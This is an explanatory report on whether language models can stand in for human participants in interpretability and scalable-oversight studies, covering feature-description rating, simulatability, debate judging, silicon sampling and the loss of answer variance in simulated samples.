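# Can language models stand in for human subjects in interpretability and oversight studies?

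## What human subjects do in interpretability and oversight studies

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms people can follow, why an AI system produces its outputs. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise such systems by checking their answers and correcting them when they go wrong. Both run experiments on people because explanations have to make sense to the people who read them, and supervision methods have to work for supervisors who get tired, skim, and sometimes believe well-worded lies. Researchers recruit volunteers or pay crowd workers, show them explanations or arguments, and record how they respond.

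In recent years many researchers have given some of this work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes such models as "stand-ins for human judges". This report uses "stand-in" for any language model that supplies the answers a human participant would otherwise have given. Whether the swap is harmless depends a good deal on what the participant was there to do.

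### Rating, predicting and judging

In a rating task, participants read an explanation and score it. The explanation may cover something as small as a single neuron. *Neurons* are the simple units that make up a neural network, and each one takes on a number, its activation, for every word or piece of a word that the network processes. To explain a neuron, researchers collect texts on which its activation is high and try to summarize what those texts have in common. This summary is called a *feature description*. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so much current work uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to re-express the activations of the first as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any given moment. Each entry in the list is a *feature*, and features tend to be easier to describe than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions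 of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied autoencoders with up to 262,000 features each, fewer than 60 of which were active at once.

In the study by Paulo and colleagues, human raters marked 81 descriptions of features against 700 snippets of text. Each snippet had the words on which the feature was active highlighted, and the four-point scale ran from "unrelated" to a full account of those words. In an invented example of nearly the same task, a participant is given the description "names of rivers" and the sentence "The barge reached the Danube at dusk", with "Danube" highlighted, and gives the description full marks. The next sentence is "She kept her savings in a bank in Leeds", with "bank" highlighted, and the participant lowers the mark because the description now looks too narrow.

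In other rating tasks, participants report their own state of mind. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 studies of explanations with human participants, many of which had people agree or disagree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". These answers are easy to collect but hard to trust, because people often misjudge how much they have understood. Across the survey, explanations raised perceived understanding much more reliably than actual understanding.

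Prediction tasks test how well a participant understands a model. *Simulatability* is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation of that model, and the *simulator* is the human or machine making the predictions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described two forms of the task that researchers still use. In forward simulation, the participant gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and must work out what change to the input would have produced a different one.

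Suppose a chatbot says that a vegetarian cannot eat a certain soup because it contains fish stock. A study participant must then predict whether the chatbot will say that a vegetarian can eat a risotto made with the same stock. Most people will predict "no". If the chatbot answers "yes", the explanation has misled them about its behavior, even if it sounded sensible. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes a human test of this general kind with 28 volunteers. All were university students, and 18 rated themselves very familiar with language models, so they were not very typical of the public.

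Human subjects act as judges in studies of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to maintain than to refute, so that an opponent will expose it. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

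For instance, the question might be whether the ship's doctor in a short story knew about the poison. One system argues that she did and quotes a line in which she locks the medicine cabinet. The other replies with a later line in which she asks who has the key. The judge has not read the story and must decide from the quotations and arguments.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran this experiment with human judges and science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story. The debaters were people in most sessions and GPT-4 in some. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who continued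 twice would score −0.42 with a final probability of 80% on the correct answer, and −2.42 with 80% on the wrong one. The rule therefore rewards judges for reporting what they believe and for not prolonging the session unnecessarily. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy.

### Why researchers want to replace people

The obvious reason to replace human subjects with language models is money. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, labelled a dataset in two days for 122 dollars, while paid crowd workers took several weeks and cost 4,508 dollars. Labelling data is simpler than taking part in an experiment on explanations, but a 37-fold difference in cost is still a strong incentive.

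Time matters as much as cost. Michael and colleagues needed 19 people and took from February to August 2023 to compare four conditions. Kenton and colleagues said they used model judges to cut costs and iterate faster. They covered nine tasks and several oversight methods with roughly five million calls to language models, a workload no university could staff with people.

The number of conditions is troublesome because it grows by multiplication. Four types of explanation, three AI systems and three datasets give 36 combinations, so a study with 30 participants per combination needs 1,080 people. One of the largest studies in the survey by Rong and colleagues recruited 1,250 people for five conditions.

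Neurons and features are too numerous for people to describe by hand in practice. In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A person who spent one minute on each would need 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years. Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million of them with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, costs 200 dollars.

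Experts are hard to recruit because they are few and busy. Rong and colleagues reviewed one study with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists, and they cite an earlier review in which most studies of experts had five to ten participants. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) suggest using models to filter out poor explanations before clinicians see them. The best models in their trial reproduced six of nine statistical results from one earlier human study, but the trial involved no clinicians.

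Researchers often evaluate explanation methods without human subjects. Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations involve them. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed three ways to evaluate an explanation: with experts doing their real work, with lay people doing a simplified task, or with no people, using a formal measure such as the number of factors the explanation mentions. They thought formal measures most appropriate once human experiments had validated them, but also allowed them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. A language model standing in for human subjects will therefore often replace a formal measure, and may well be an improvement on it. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, recommend stand-ins on these grounds, to complement user testing and reduce reliance on formal measures.

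### The person as instrument and the person as object of study

In the river example, the researcher uses the participant as a measuring instrument, to find out whether the description fits the words on which the feature was active and those on which it was inactive. The participant's opinion matters only as evidence of that fit, so another reader who could judge it more accurately would be better. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) builds on this idea. It allows a researcher to use a model to label data if the model's labels are at least as good as those one more human recruit would provide, allowing for the difference in cost.

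In the soup example, the researcher might instead want to know whether the chatbot's explanation will mislead the public, which makes people the object of study. A stand-in whose training data included a great deal about the inconsistencies of chatbots might correctly predict "yes" for the risotto, when nearly every human participant would get it wrong. The researcher would then conclude that the explanation misleads nobody, when it actually misleads almost everyone. Making the stand-in even more accurate would not correct this error.

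*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines whether models can replace the native speakers who check grammar tests. These tests are built from pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". Native speakers check the pairs because they sometimes disagree with the test's makers about which sentence is acceptable. On 348 English pairs, three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) each chose the same sentence as the human majority about 94 to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the check is meant to catch pairs whose label people do not support, and the models caught between 9 and 20% of these, while a single human judge caught 47%. Because most labels are fine, a checker that nearly always agrees with the label will look accurate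 even if it misses most of the bad pairs. The size of the failure is uncertain, since the English set had only 19 bad pairs, and on a larger French set with 112 bad pairs the models came much closer to a single judge (38 to 46%, against 50%).

All three jobs can fall on either side of the line, depending on what the researcher wants to find out.

| Job | Person as instrument | Person as object of study |
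|---|---|---|
| Rating | Does this description fit these texts? | Do readers find this explanation clear? |
| Predicting | Is there enough information in the explanation to predict the model? | Will the model's users predict it better after reading the explanation? |
| Judging | Which answer is correct? | How often do false arguments persuade people? |

Of these roles, judging is the easiest to misclassify. In a working oversight system, the judge is a tool for getting correct answers, but in an experiment on that system, the judge's mistakes are the result. A model that never fell for a false argument would therefore make an excellent overseer but a very poor substitute for a human subject. If the eventual overseer will also be a language model, however, a language model is the right subject and need not resemble a person. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026)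 gives the general rule that whether a model must resemble people depends on the claim, and that for a claim about people, the researcher must demonstrate the resemblance rather than assume it.

### Three standards of match

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence researchers offer when they argue that models can replace participants. It finds that they judge resemblance by quite different measures, from the direction of an effect to the accuracy of individual answers. Three standards of resemblance cover most of what matters for studies of explanations and oversight.

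The loosest is *the same conclusion for the whole study*. If people do better with explanation A than with explanation B, so does the stand-in. This can happen even when the stand-in's scores are wrong throughout, much as two badly set thermometers can agree on which of two rooms is warmer. Kenny and colleagues state a condition for it. Let *m*(A) and *m*(B) be the average human scores, with *m*(A) the higher, and let *e*(A) and *e*(B) be the stand-in's errors, meaning its average score minus the human one. The order is safe whenever

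|*e*(A) − *e*(B)| < *m*(A) − *m*(B).

Suppose people rate explanation A 3.4 out of 5 on average and explanation B 3.0, while the model standing in for them rates A 4.5 and B 4.3. The model overrates A by 1.1 and B by 1.3. Because this 0.2 difference in error is smaller than the 0.4 gap between the human ratings, A still scores higher, but by half the true margin. If the model had rated A 4.3 and B 4.5, its errors would have differed by 0.6 and B would have scored higher. Such a reversal is most likely when people rate two explanations almost equally, which is common when researchers compare refinements of one method. Researchers can't calculate the errors for a new study without some human ratings.

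A stricter standard is *the same distribution of answers*. If half of the participants rate an explanation 1 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3. A stand-in that always answers 3 matches the average but misses the disagreement. Distributions matter whenever the researcher needs to know how many people respond in a certain way, such as how many users an explanation will mislead. A method that misleads one reader in ten may be unacceptable even if the average reader does well with it.

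The strictest kind of match is *the same answer case by case*. Suppose an experimenter shows people ten explanations, and numbers 1, 2 and 3 mislead them. A stand-in misled by numbers 8, 9 and 10 would get the proportion right, but anyone who used it to decide which explanations to rewrite would choose the wrong ones. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues call this kind of match "absolute alignment", and use "general alignment" for agreement on a study's findings. Some researchers go further and try to predict the answers of particular individuals. People are not fully consistent, so a stand-in can't be expected to match them perfectly. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that built simulations of 1,000 interviewed people and judged each simulation against how well the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

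A perfect case-by-case match would guarantee the other two, but a good one might not, because its errors may be concentrated in the few cases the study was about, as they were with the 19 English sentence pairs.

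## Three positions on replacing people with language models

Researchers who agree on how closely a model should match human subjects can still disagree about what meeting that standard would allow. Some think a model that matches people well enough can replace them in many studies. Others would use models to add to human data but never to replace it. A third group thinks the idea of replacement reflects a misunderstanding of what language models are, or of why researchers involve people. Almost everyone, whatever their position, approves of trying out a study on a model before running it on people.

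### Replacement is workable for many purposes

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed sixteen proposals to replace participants with models, three of them commercial products, and classed ten as favoring the idea with few or no reservations. Fourteen were meant to speed up research, and six were meant to spare people from harmful experiments, such as tests of what to say to someone who is suicidal.

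The theoretical case for replacing people with language models is that a system trained on what people write must learn a good deal about how they behave. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call language models "implicit computational models of humans" and compare them to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Economists give this agent money, information and preferences, then work out what it would do. Horton and colleagues propose doing the same with a language model.

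Bombassei De Bona and colleagues describe language models both as a complement to user studies of explanations and as an alternative to them. Besides the cost of user studies, they criticize the lack of a standard design. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) adds that people differ widely over what counts as a reasonable explanation, so two user studies of the same method may disagree. A model could serve as a common benchmark, but if readers do differ, relying on one model's judgments will hide their disagreement. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues would not use models to replace interviews or measures of real trust, and they expect problems in fields that the model's training data did not cover.

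*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) concludes that language models with a persona prompt, an instruction that tells the model which person to answer as, can reliably supervise debate. Its judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with help from either debate or consultancy. Models with a persona prompt were more accurate than both the human judges and models without one. This supports using them as overseers, but not as substitutes for human subjects, because they must have answered some questions differently from people to be more accurate.

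The fullest defense comes from social science. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) want simulations accurate enough for researchers to use the output as if it had come from human subjects. They name five obstacles: simulated answers vary too little, misrepresent particular groups, are skewed toward pleasing the user, may come from processes unlike human thought, and may go wrong in unfamiliar settings. They think all five can be addressed, though the last two are harder. They attribute much of the trouble to the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. Companies want assistants to be agreeable and unprejudiced, which makes it harder to simulate real people's stubbornness and prejudice. Researchers could train models further on data from past experiments, put a long interview with a real person into the prompt,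 or ask the model to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of playing a person.

Anthis and colleagues currently recommend simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies. In their view, complete studies without people would come later, including ones that nobody could run on people, such as a trial of a national policy. In July 2025, Anthis predicted in Stanford's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) is less optimistic. It distinguishes mistakes in how researchers use models, which better design can correct, from limits of the models themselves, and focuses on those limits.

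### Models may supplement human data but not replace it

Hullman and colleagues object to the common practice of showing that a model reproduces some human results and then relying on it in related cases where there is no human data. They do not deny that models often resemble people. Drawing on econometric work by Ludwig and others, they set two conditions for safely substituting models for people.

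One condition is that the model has not already seen the material. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 study they reproduced may have been in their models' training data. Kenny and colleagues also took their human findings from published studies and recruited nobody new. Published studies provide human data for comparison, but they are also the studies a model is most likely to have seen in training. In the university's article, Stanford researcher Luke Hewitt partly addresses this problem by reporting that GPT-4 predicted experiments published after its training about as well as older ones. But he adds that newer models are harder to vet, because their training data include more recent studies and some can search the web. Testing them properly may require an archive of experiments that have never been online.

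The other condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. A small average error does not guarantee this. Suppose a study asks whether novices accept wrong advice from an AI system more often than experts do. Novices accept it 60% of the time and experts 50%, but a stand-in puts the figures at 56% and 54%. With equal numbers of novices and experts, its average error is zero, yet a gap of ten points has shrunk to two. In general,

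estimated gap = true gap + Cov(*Z*, *ε*) / Var(*Z*),

where *Z* is 1 for a novice and 0 for an expert, and *ε* is the stand-in's error in percentage points. Here the last term is −2 / 0.25, or −8. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a researcher who already knew that the errors were harmless would hardly need the simulation.

They would still use models in two ways. One is to combine a large set of model answers with a smaller set of human ones and correct for the difference, which is called statistical calibration. In the version van Loon and Kanopka propose in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, the researcher has a model's prediction for everyone in a randomized experiment but real answers from only some of them. David Broska, one of Hullman's co-authors, told Stanford that "your experiment needs to ground out in human data".

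Researchers can also use models to decide what to test on people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) simulates participants to look for faults in a study before people take it. *ConSim* (2025), by Poché and colleagues, could serve a similar purpose in interpretability. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), *ConSim* uses a language model as the simulator, with and without explanations, and ranks explanation methods by the results. Researchers could use such a ranking to choose which methods to test in a human study, and the order would only need to be roughly right.

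Both uses have problems. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure a model's errors would be just as happy using those answers alone. Adding the model's answers has so far produced only modest gains in precision. In pilot studies, even a slight bias in the model can lead researchers to pursue effects that do not exist or drop designs that would have worked, because many effects in behavioral science are small.

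*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) takes a position between this one and replacement. It proposes that researchers calibrate and validate a model on human participants, then use it to estimate averages in bulk. It rules out using the model to predict how individuals behave, or to support safety-critical claims without independent human validation. The second restriction would presumably apply to some oversight experiments.

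### Replacement is a mistake in kind

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin thinks people who argue for replacement misunderstand what language models are. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) identifies six fallacies behind their argument.

The *token prediction as human intelligence fallacy* is the mistake of treating a text predictor as a mind. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and has none of the bodily and social experience from which human thinking develops. Lin's example is the unfinished sentence "Mao Zedong was...". A model trained only on English text would probably continue it less kindly than one trained only on simplified Chinese, and neither continuation would be an opinion about Mao. Lin may well be right, but a pollster needs to know what people would answer, and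 a system without opinions could in principle predict that. Lin partly concedes this, saying that the nature of the model might matter less if it behaved like the average person.

Lin calls the assumption that a language model behaves like the average person the *average human fallacy*. Developers try to make models better than people, and on some classic puzzles they have succeeded. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. GPT-4, from 2023, outperformed people on such problems, so a researcher who used it to study hasty reasoning would find less of it than people show. This is the most damaging of the six objections for studies of explanations and debates, which often measure people's mistakes. Anthis and colleagues can reply that developers trained these models to be right,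 and that researchers could train others to be wrong in human ways.

The *alignment as explanation fallacy* is concluding that a model works as people do because its answers match theirs. Different mechanisms can produce the same output, as when a digital watch and a mechanical clock show the same time. Lin illustrates the fallacy with false-belief tests, in which someone moves an object while a character is away and the reader must say where the character will look for it. Models did as well as people on the standard version but struggled when researchers made small changes to the story.

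One reasonable reply is what Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, calls reliabilism, the view that a simulation nobody understands may still deserve trust if it has a good record of accuracy. Sailors can use tide tables without knowing how to calculate them. But a good record only supports trust in situations similar to those it covers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot simulate people in scenarios too far from their training data, and reports that models do not react as people do to small rewordings that change the meaning. Interpretability researchers often test kinds of explanation that nobody has seen before, so they have the least evidence of a simulation's accuracy when they most need it.

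The *anthropomorphism fallacy* is treating a model as if it were a person. Lin's example is the claim that a given model "can act as only a single participant", when the same model can answer as a teenager or a senior citizen. This is an odd argument against replacement, since the mistake leads researchers to expect too little of models. The opposite mistake, counting a thousand runs of one model as a thousand participants, seems more dangerous because it gives a very precise estimate of what the model answers without bringing researchers any closer to knowing what people would answer. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues averaged repeated runs in one analysis and counted each run as a participant in another.

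A researcher commits the *identity essentialization fallacy* by telling a model to answer as a "Black woman" and treating the result as what Black women think. Lin prefers to describe a particular person, such as a young entrepreneur in Atlanta interested in sustainable fashion, but admits that the researcher's choice of details may also reflect preconceptions. This objection applies to prompts that rely on bare demographic labels, which Anthis and colleagues also advise against.

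Finally, the *substitution fallacy* is accepting model answers as direct evidence about people. Attitudes to a new technology can shift quickly, while a model's training data stay fixed. Researchers have to ask people to find out whether the model is still right, and if they must do this for every study, the saving is lost. A model that passed occasional checks, like those laboratories make on their scales, could still save most of the human work. But nobody knows how far a check on one study applies to the next, which is what worries Hullman and colleagues.

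Lin's practical advice is milder than the list suggests. The journal version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, separates technical limitations, which engineering can address, from conceptual ones. Lin recommends using models for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses, provided that researchers validate the outputs against human data. Hullman and colleagues would mostly agree with this advice.

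Most of the six objections do not apply when the person is only an instrument. Someone who checks whether "names of rivers" fits a set of highlighted words need not be average, hold opinions or belong to any group. The statistical objection is harder to rule out. Replying to a reader of the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman says the same conditions apply when researchers use models to label text. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, model labels were 90% accurate, yet 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A model that marked descriptions of programming features more generously than descriptions of poetry features would bias a comparison between the two, even if its marks were accurate on average. But Hullman expects models to save more work in labelling than in simulating participants,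 because labels are usually less noisy than survey and experiment responses.

### Participation as a purpose in itself

Agnew and colleagues make an objection that would hold even if models predicted every answer correctly. They grant that technical progress may fix many current faults, including invented facts and attitudes frozen at the time of training. But they think replacing people conflicts with three values that human participation serves: representation, inclusion and understanding.

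Agnew and colleagues use "representation" to mean making people's interests present in a project and responding when those interests change, and "inclusion" to mean giving people some power over the project. Participants can withhold their data, withdraw, complain, or report misconduct to a regulator or a newspaper. A language model standing in for them does none of these things, so replacing participants leaves developers with more control, even if the model predicts the participants' answers accurately. Agnew and colleagues find it especially troubling when researchers simulate marginalized groups to make their data more diverse, because the real members of those groups are again excluded.

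One reply is that many studies give participants very little power to begin with. A crowd worker who marks descriptions of neurons has no say in what the researcher does with them. Agnew and colleagues answer that even people who label data can refuse or object, and that developers should ask them whether they want to give up the role. This seems a weak reason to keep people checking thousands of feature descriptions, but it is much stronger when a study helps decide what explanation a bank owes someone whose loan application it rejected.

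The remaining value, understanding, depends on what Agnew and colleagues call the possibility of "trading places". A researcher takes a high rating to mean a strong preference partly because the researcher can imagine giving that rating. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that appears in a laboratory and enters a two on a seven-point scale by moving what may be its arms. Nobody could say whether the alien preferred anything. They extend the argument to data labelling, where developers have to see a task as the labellers do to write clear instructions and notice misunderstandings.

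Researchers can avoid this problem with feature descriptions, because they can check a model's predictions of whether a feature was active on a given word against the recorded activations, without imagining the model's point of view. They have no similar record for checking a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm".

### The factual questions in dispute

Experiments can't show whether participation is valuable in itself, but they can settle much of the rest:

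- Do simulated answers vary as much as human ones, or do they bunch around a typical answer? Anthis and colleagues expect better prompts and training to restore the variety.
- Are stand-ins less accurate about minority views, and does a persona prompt produce what members of a group think or what outsiders imagine they think?
- When researchers show people one thing and not another, do simulated answers shift in the same direction and by the same amount? *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) proposes a simple test: keep the design and analysis, replace the people, and see whether the conclusions change.
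- Do models that read explanations actually use them? *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation and predict the output without it.
- How accurately can models score feature descriptions?
- Do model judges reach the same verdicts as human judges in debates, and do the same false arguments persuade them?
- Which biases do model judges share with people, and which would a human study fail to reveal?
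- How many human answers does it take to test a stand-in and correct its errors, and is the stand-in still worth using after that?

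## Do simulated answers match the spread of human answers?

Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys. Survey organizations publish thousands of answers along with each respondent's age, education and politics, so researchers can simulate the same people and compare the answers. Studies of explanations seldom offer so much data. A rating of an explanation on a five-point scale has the same form as a survey answer, but respondents in these surveys didn't rate explanations of AI systems, so the results may not carry over exactly.

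### How silicon sampling works

*Silicon sampling* means having a language model answer a survey many times, each time as a person with stated attributes, to obtain a synthetic sample. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. It works roughly like this:

1. Pick a real respondent from an existing survey and turn their recorded attributes into a short backstory, such as "I am 52. I live in Ohio. I am a moderate Democrat."
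2. Add the beginning of an answer to the survey question, such as "In the last election I voted for".
3. Let the model continue the text, and record the continuation as that person's answer.
4. Repeat for every respondent in the survey, then count the answers as if people had given them.

The backstories come from real respondents for a statistical reason. Let *V* be a person's vote and *B* their backstory. The share of people voting a certain way is

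P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) P(*B*), summed over all backstories.

GPT-3 learned both how common each backstory is, P(*B*), and how people with that backstory vote, P(*V* | *B*), from internet text, whose writers are not a representative sample of voters. Argyle and colleagues kept the model's P(*V* | *B*) but replaced its P(*B*) with the frequencies in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. This corrects the mix of backstories in the sample, but it does not correct the answers the model gives for each backstory.

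Early results were encouraging. In one test, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people then guessed that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by humans. On vote choice, *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and human answers. That test was fairly easy because the backstories given to the model named each person's party, which strongly predicts how an American votes. Argyle and colleagues added that their results did not imply GPT-3 could simulate a specific individual.

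Researchers now mostly use chat models, so they write a persona prompt ("You are a 52-year-old man from Ohio...") instead of the backstory Argyle and colleagues used. The rest of the method has changed little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) examined 75 preprints that used it between January 2023 and mid-2026. In 66, researchers asked the questions singly or in small groups and reset the model in between. In 17, they put the whole questionnaire into one prompt (eight did both). Resetting keeps one question from influencing the next, but it also removes earlier answers that should inform later ones. For example, if a simulated person has just been described as deeply religious in one answer, the model answers the next question, about heaven, without that information.

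### Averages

Simulated averages are often roughly right, but how close they come depends on the subject. Lam and colleagues simulated the 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. They described each person to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model of March 2026, by 14 attributes, and collected 30 sets of answers per person. Across 27 questions, the simulated average missed the human one by 0.40 standard deviations when they reset the model between questions, and by 0.37 when they asked everything at once. (The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average.)

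With resets, the error was 0.31 standard deviations on questions about ethics and 0.60 on questions about immigration. Singaporeans rated how justifiable euthanasia is at 4.06 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the simulated respondents rated it at 4.34. The gap was wider on whether immigration to Singapore gives asylum to persecuted refugees, where 0 means "disagree" and 2 means "agree". Singaporeans averaged 0.52 and the simulated respondents averaged 1.76. GPT-5.4 may have been answering about immigration in general rather than immigration to Singapore.

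Lam and colleagues call this moderately faithful. It is less reassuring for a study of explanations, where a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two explanations would be a respectable finding. An equal error on both explanations would cancel out in the comparison, but an error that doubles when the subject changes from ethics to immigration may well differ between two kinds of explanation too.

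*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated and human answers to two surveys, using the same procedure for both. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and scored the gap between simulated and human answers from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. With one answer per simulated person, the gap was 0.06 to 0.09 for American social attitudes and 0.23 to 0.38 for values across 63 countries. The models may simulate Americans more accurately, but the American personas also included political views and party, which the international ones lacked, and some of the international questions had longer answer scales.

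Getting the average right is much easier than predicting what a particular person will say. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On questions about American attitudes, the table was right 59% of the time and the best model tied with it. On questions about international values, the table was right 39% of the time and the models were right between 17% and 28% of the time.

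Giving the model more information about the person helps. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models Taiwanese voters' answers to some questions and had them predict the same voters' answers to others. The models were right 52% of the time, within six percentage points of a conventional statistical model trained on the same population. Accuracy ranged from 67% on attitudes to the parties to 23% on Taiwan's sovereignty. Researchers simulating participants in a study of explanations usually have only a few demographic facts about each person, so the results with demographics alone are probably a better guide for them.

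### Spread

In the Singapore comparison, the simulated answers varied less than the human ones on all 27 questions. Their standard deviation averaged 24% of the human standard deviation with resets and 23% without. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so on a question with that average ratio, the simulated answers would have about 6% of the human variance.

On eight questions, the simulated answers did not vary. For example, when asked whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits one is not entitled to, real Singaporeans averaged 2.51 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.20, while every simulated Singaporean chose 1, "never justifiable". The exception was homosexuality, where the simulated answers had about 70% of the human spread. Lam and colleagues think GPT-5.4 identified it as the one moral question on which Singapore is openly divided.

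Simulated samples lose answers that a real minority of people give, as well as the noise from people who misread questions, tire, or tick a box at random. A researcher might be happy to lose the noise. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) examines questions that let people tick every option that applies. Across three surveys whose simulated and real populations matched, it counts each option once for each model that answered, for a total of 128 cases. In 66 of them, none of up to 500 simulated people ticked the option. For example, 22% of Americans had visited an emergency room in the period the survey asked about, but two of the five models produced nobody who had. Two of three models produced no German who named immigration among the country's main problems, though 23% of Germans did.

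With the same fault, a simulated study could easily report that an explanation fools nobody when it fools one reader in five.

Lost spread also spoils pilot studies, the use of stand-ins that almost everyone approves of. Researchers often run a pilot to decide how many people the real study needs. A common rule for comparing two groups is

*n* ≈ 16 *s*² / *d*²,

where *n* is the number of people per group, *s* the standard deviation of the answers and *d* the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size. Suppose human ratings of an explanation have a standard deviation of 1 point and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.25. The study needs 256 people per group. A simulated pilot that kept 24% of the spread, as in Singapore, would put the number at 15. With 15 people per group, the researcher would have roughly a one-in-ten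 chance of finding the difference.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Researchers can get a distribution of answers from a language model in at least two ways. In silicon sampling, they collect answers from one simulated person at a time and count them. They can also ask the model directly what percentage of the population would choose each answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared the two methods in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 100 questions with five-point scales from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization.

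They measured error by *total variation distance*. For a human distribution *P* and a simulated distribution *Q*,

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|, summed over the possible answers *x*.

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It is also the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human ones. Suppose 10% of people choose 1, 20% choose 2, 40% choose 3, 20% choose 4 and 10% choose 5, while every simulated person chooses 3. Both averages are 3, but the distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6.

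With 100 simulated people per question, answers differed from Pew's results by an average distance of 0.46. When Jang and colleagues asked for the distribution directly, in a single call with no personas, the average distance fell to 0.22.

GPT-4o evidently has much more information about what Americans think than its samples show, so a lack of that information, the most obvious explanation for the poor samples, is ruled out. Badly chosen personas don't explain them either. Jang and colleagues tried personas drawn from the people who had answered each question, and the distance was 0.48, slightly worse if anything.

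The trouble seems to lie in the individual draw. Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same persona 50 times. For 57% of the pairs of persona and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times, and for 80% it gave one answer more than nine times in ten. Real people who share a handful of demographic facts disagree with one another constantly. A standard identity in statistics shows what happens when simulated ones do not:

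total variance = average variance within personas + variance between persona averages.

If every persona always gives its most likely answer, the first term on the right is zero. Suppose that 60% of people in every demographic group agree with a statement. The most likely answer for every persona is "agree", so 100% of simulated respondents agree. A model can produce this result even if the probabilities it assigns match the real percentages in every group. The only variation left is between groups, which may be one reason simulated groups tend to look more different from each other than real ones do.

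Ku found that conventional statistical models, like language models, lost variance on the Taiwanese survey, as one would expect from any method that outputs a best guess for each person.

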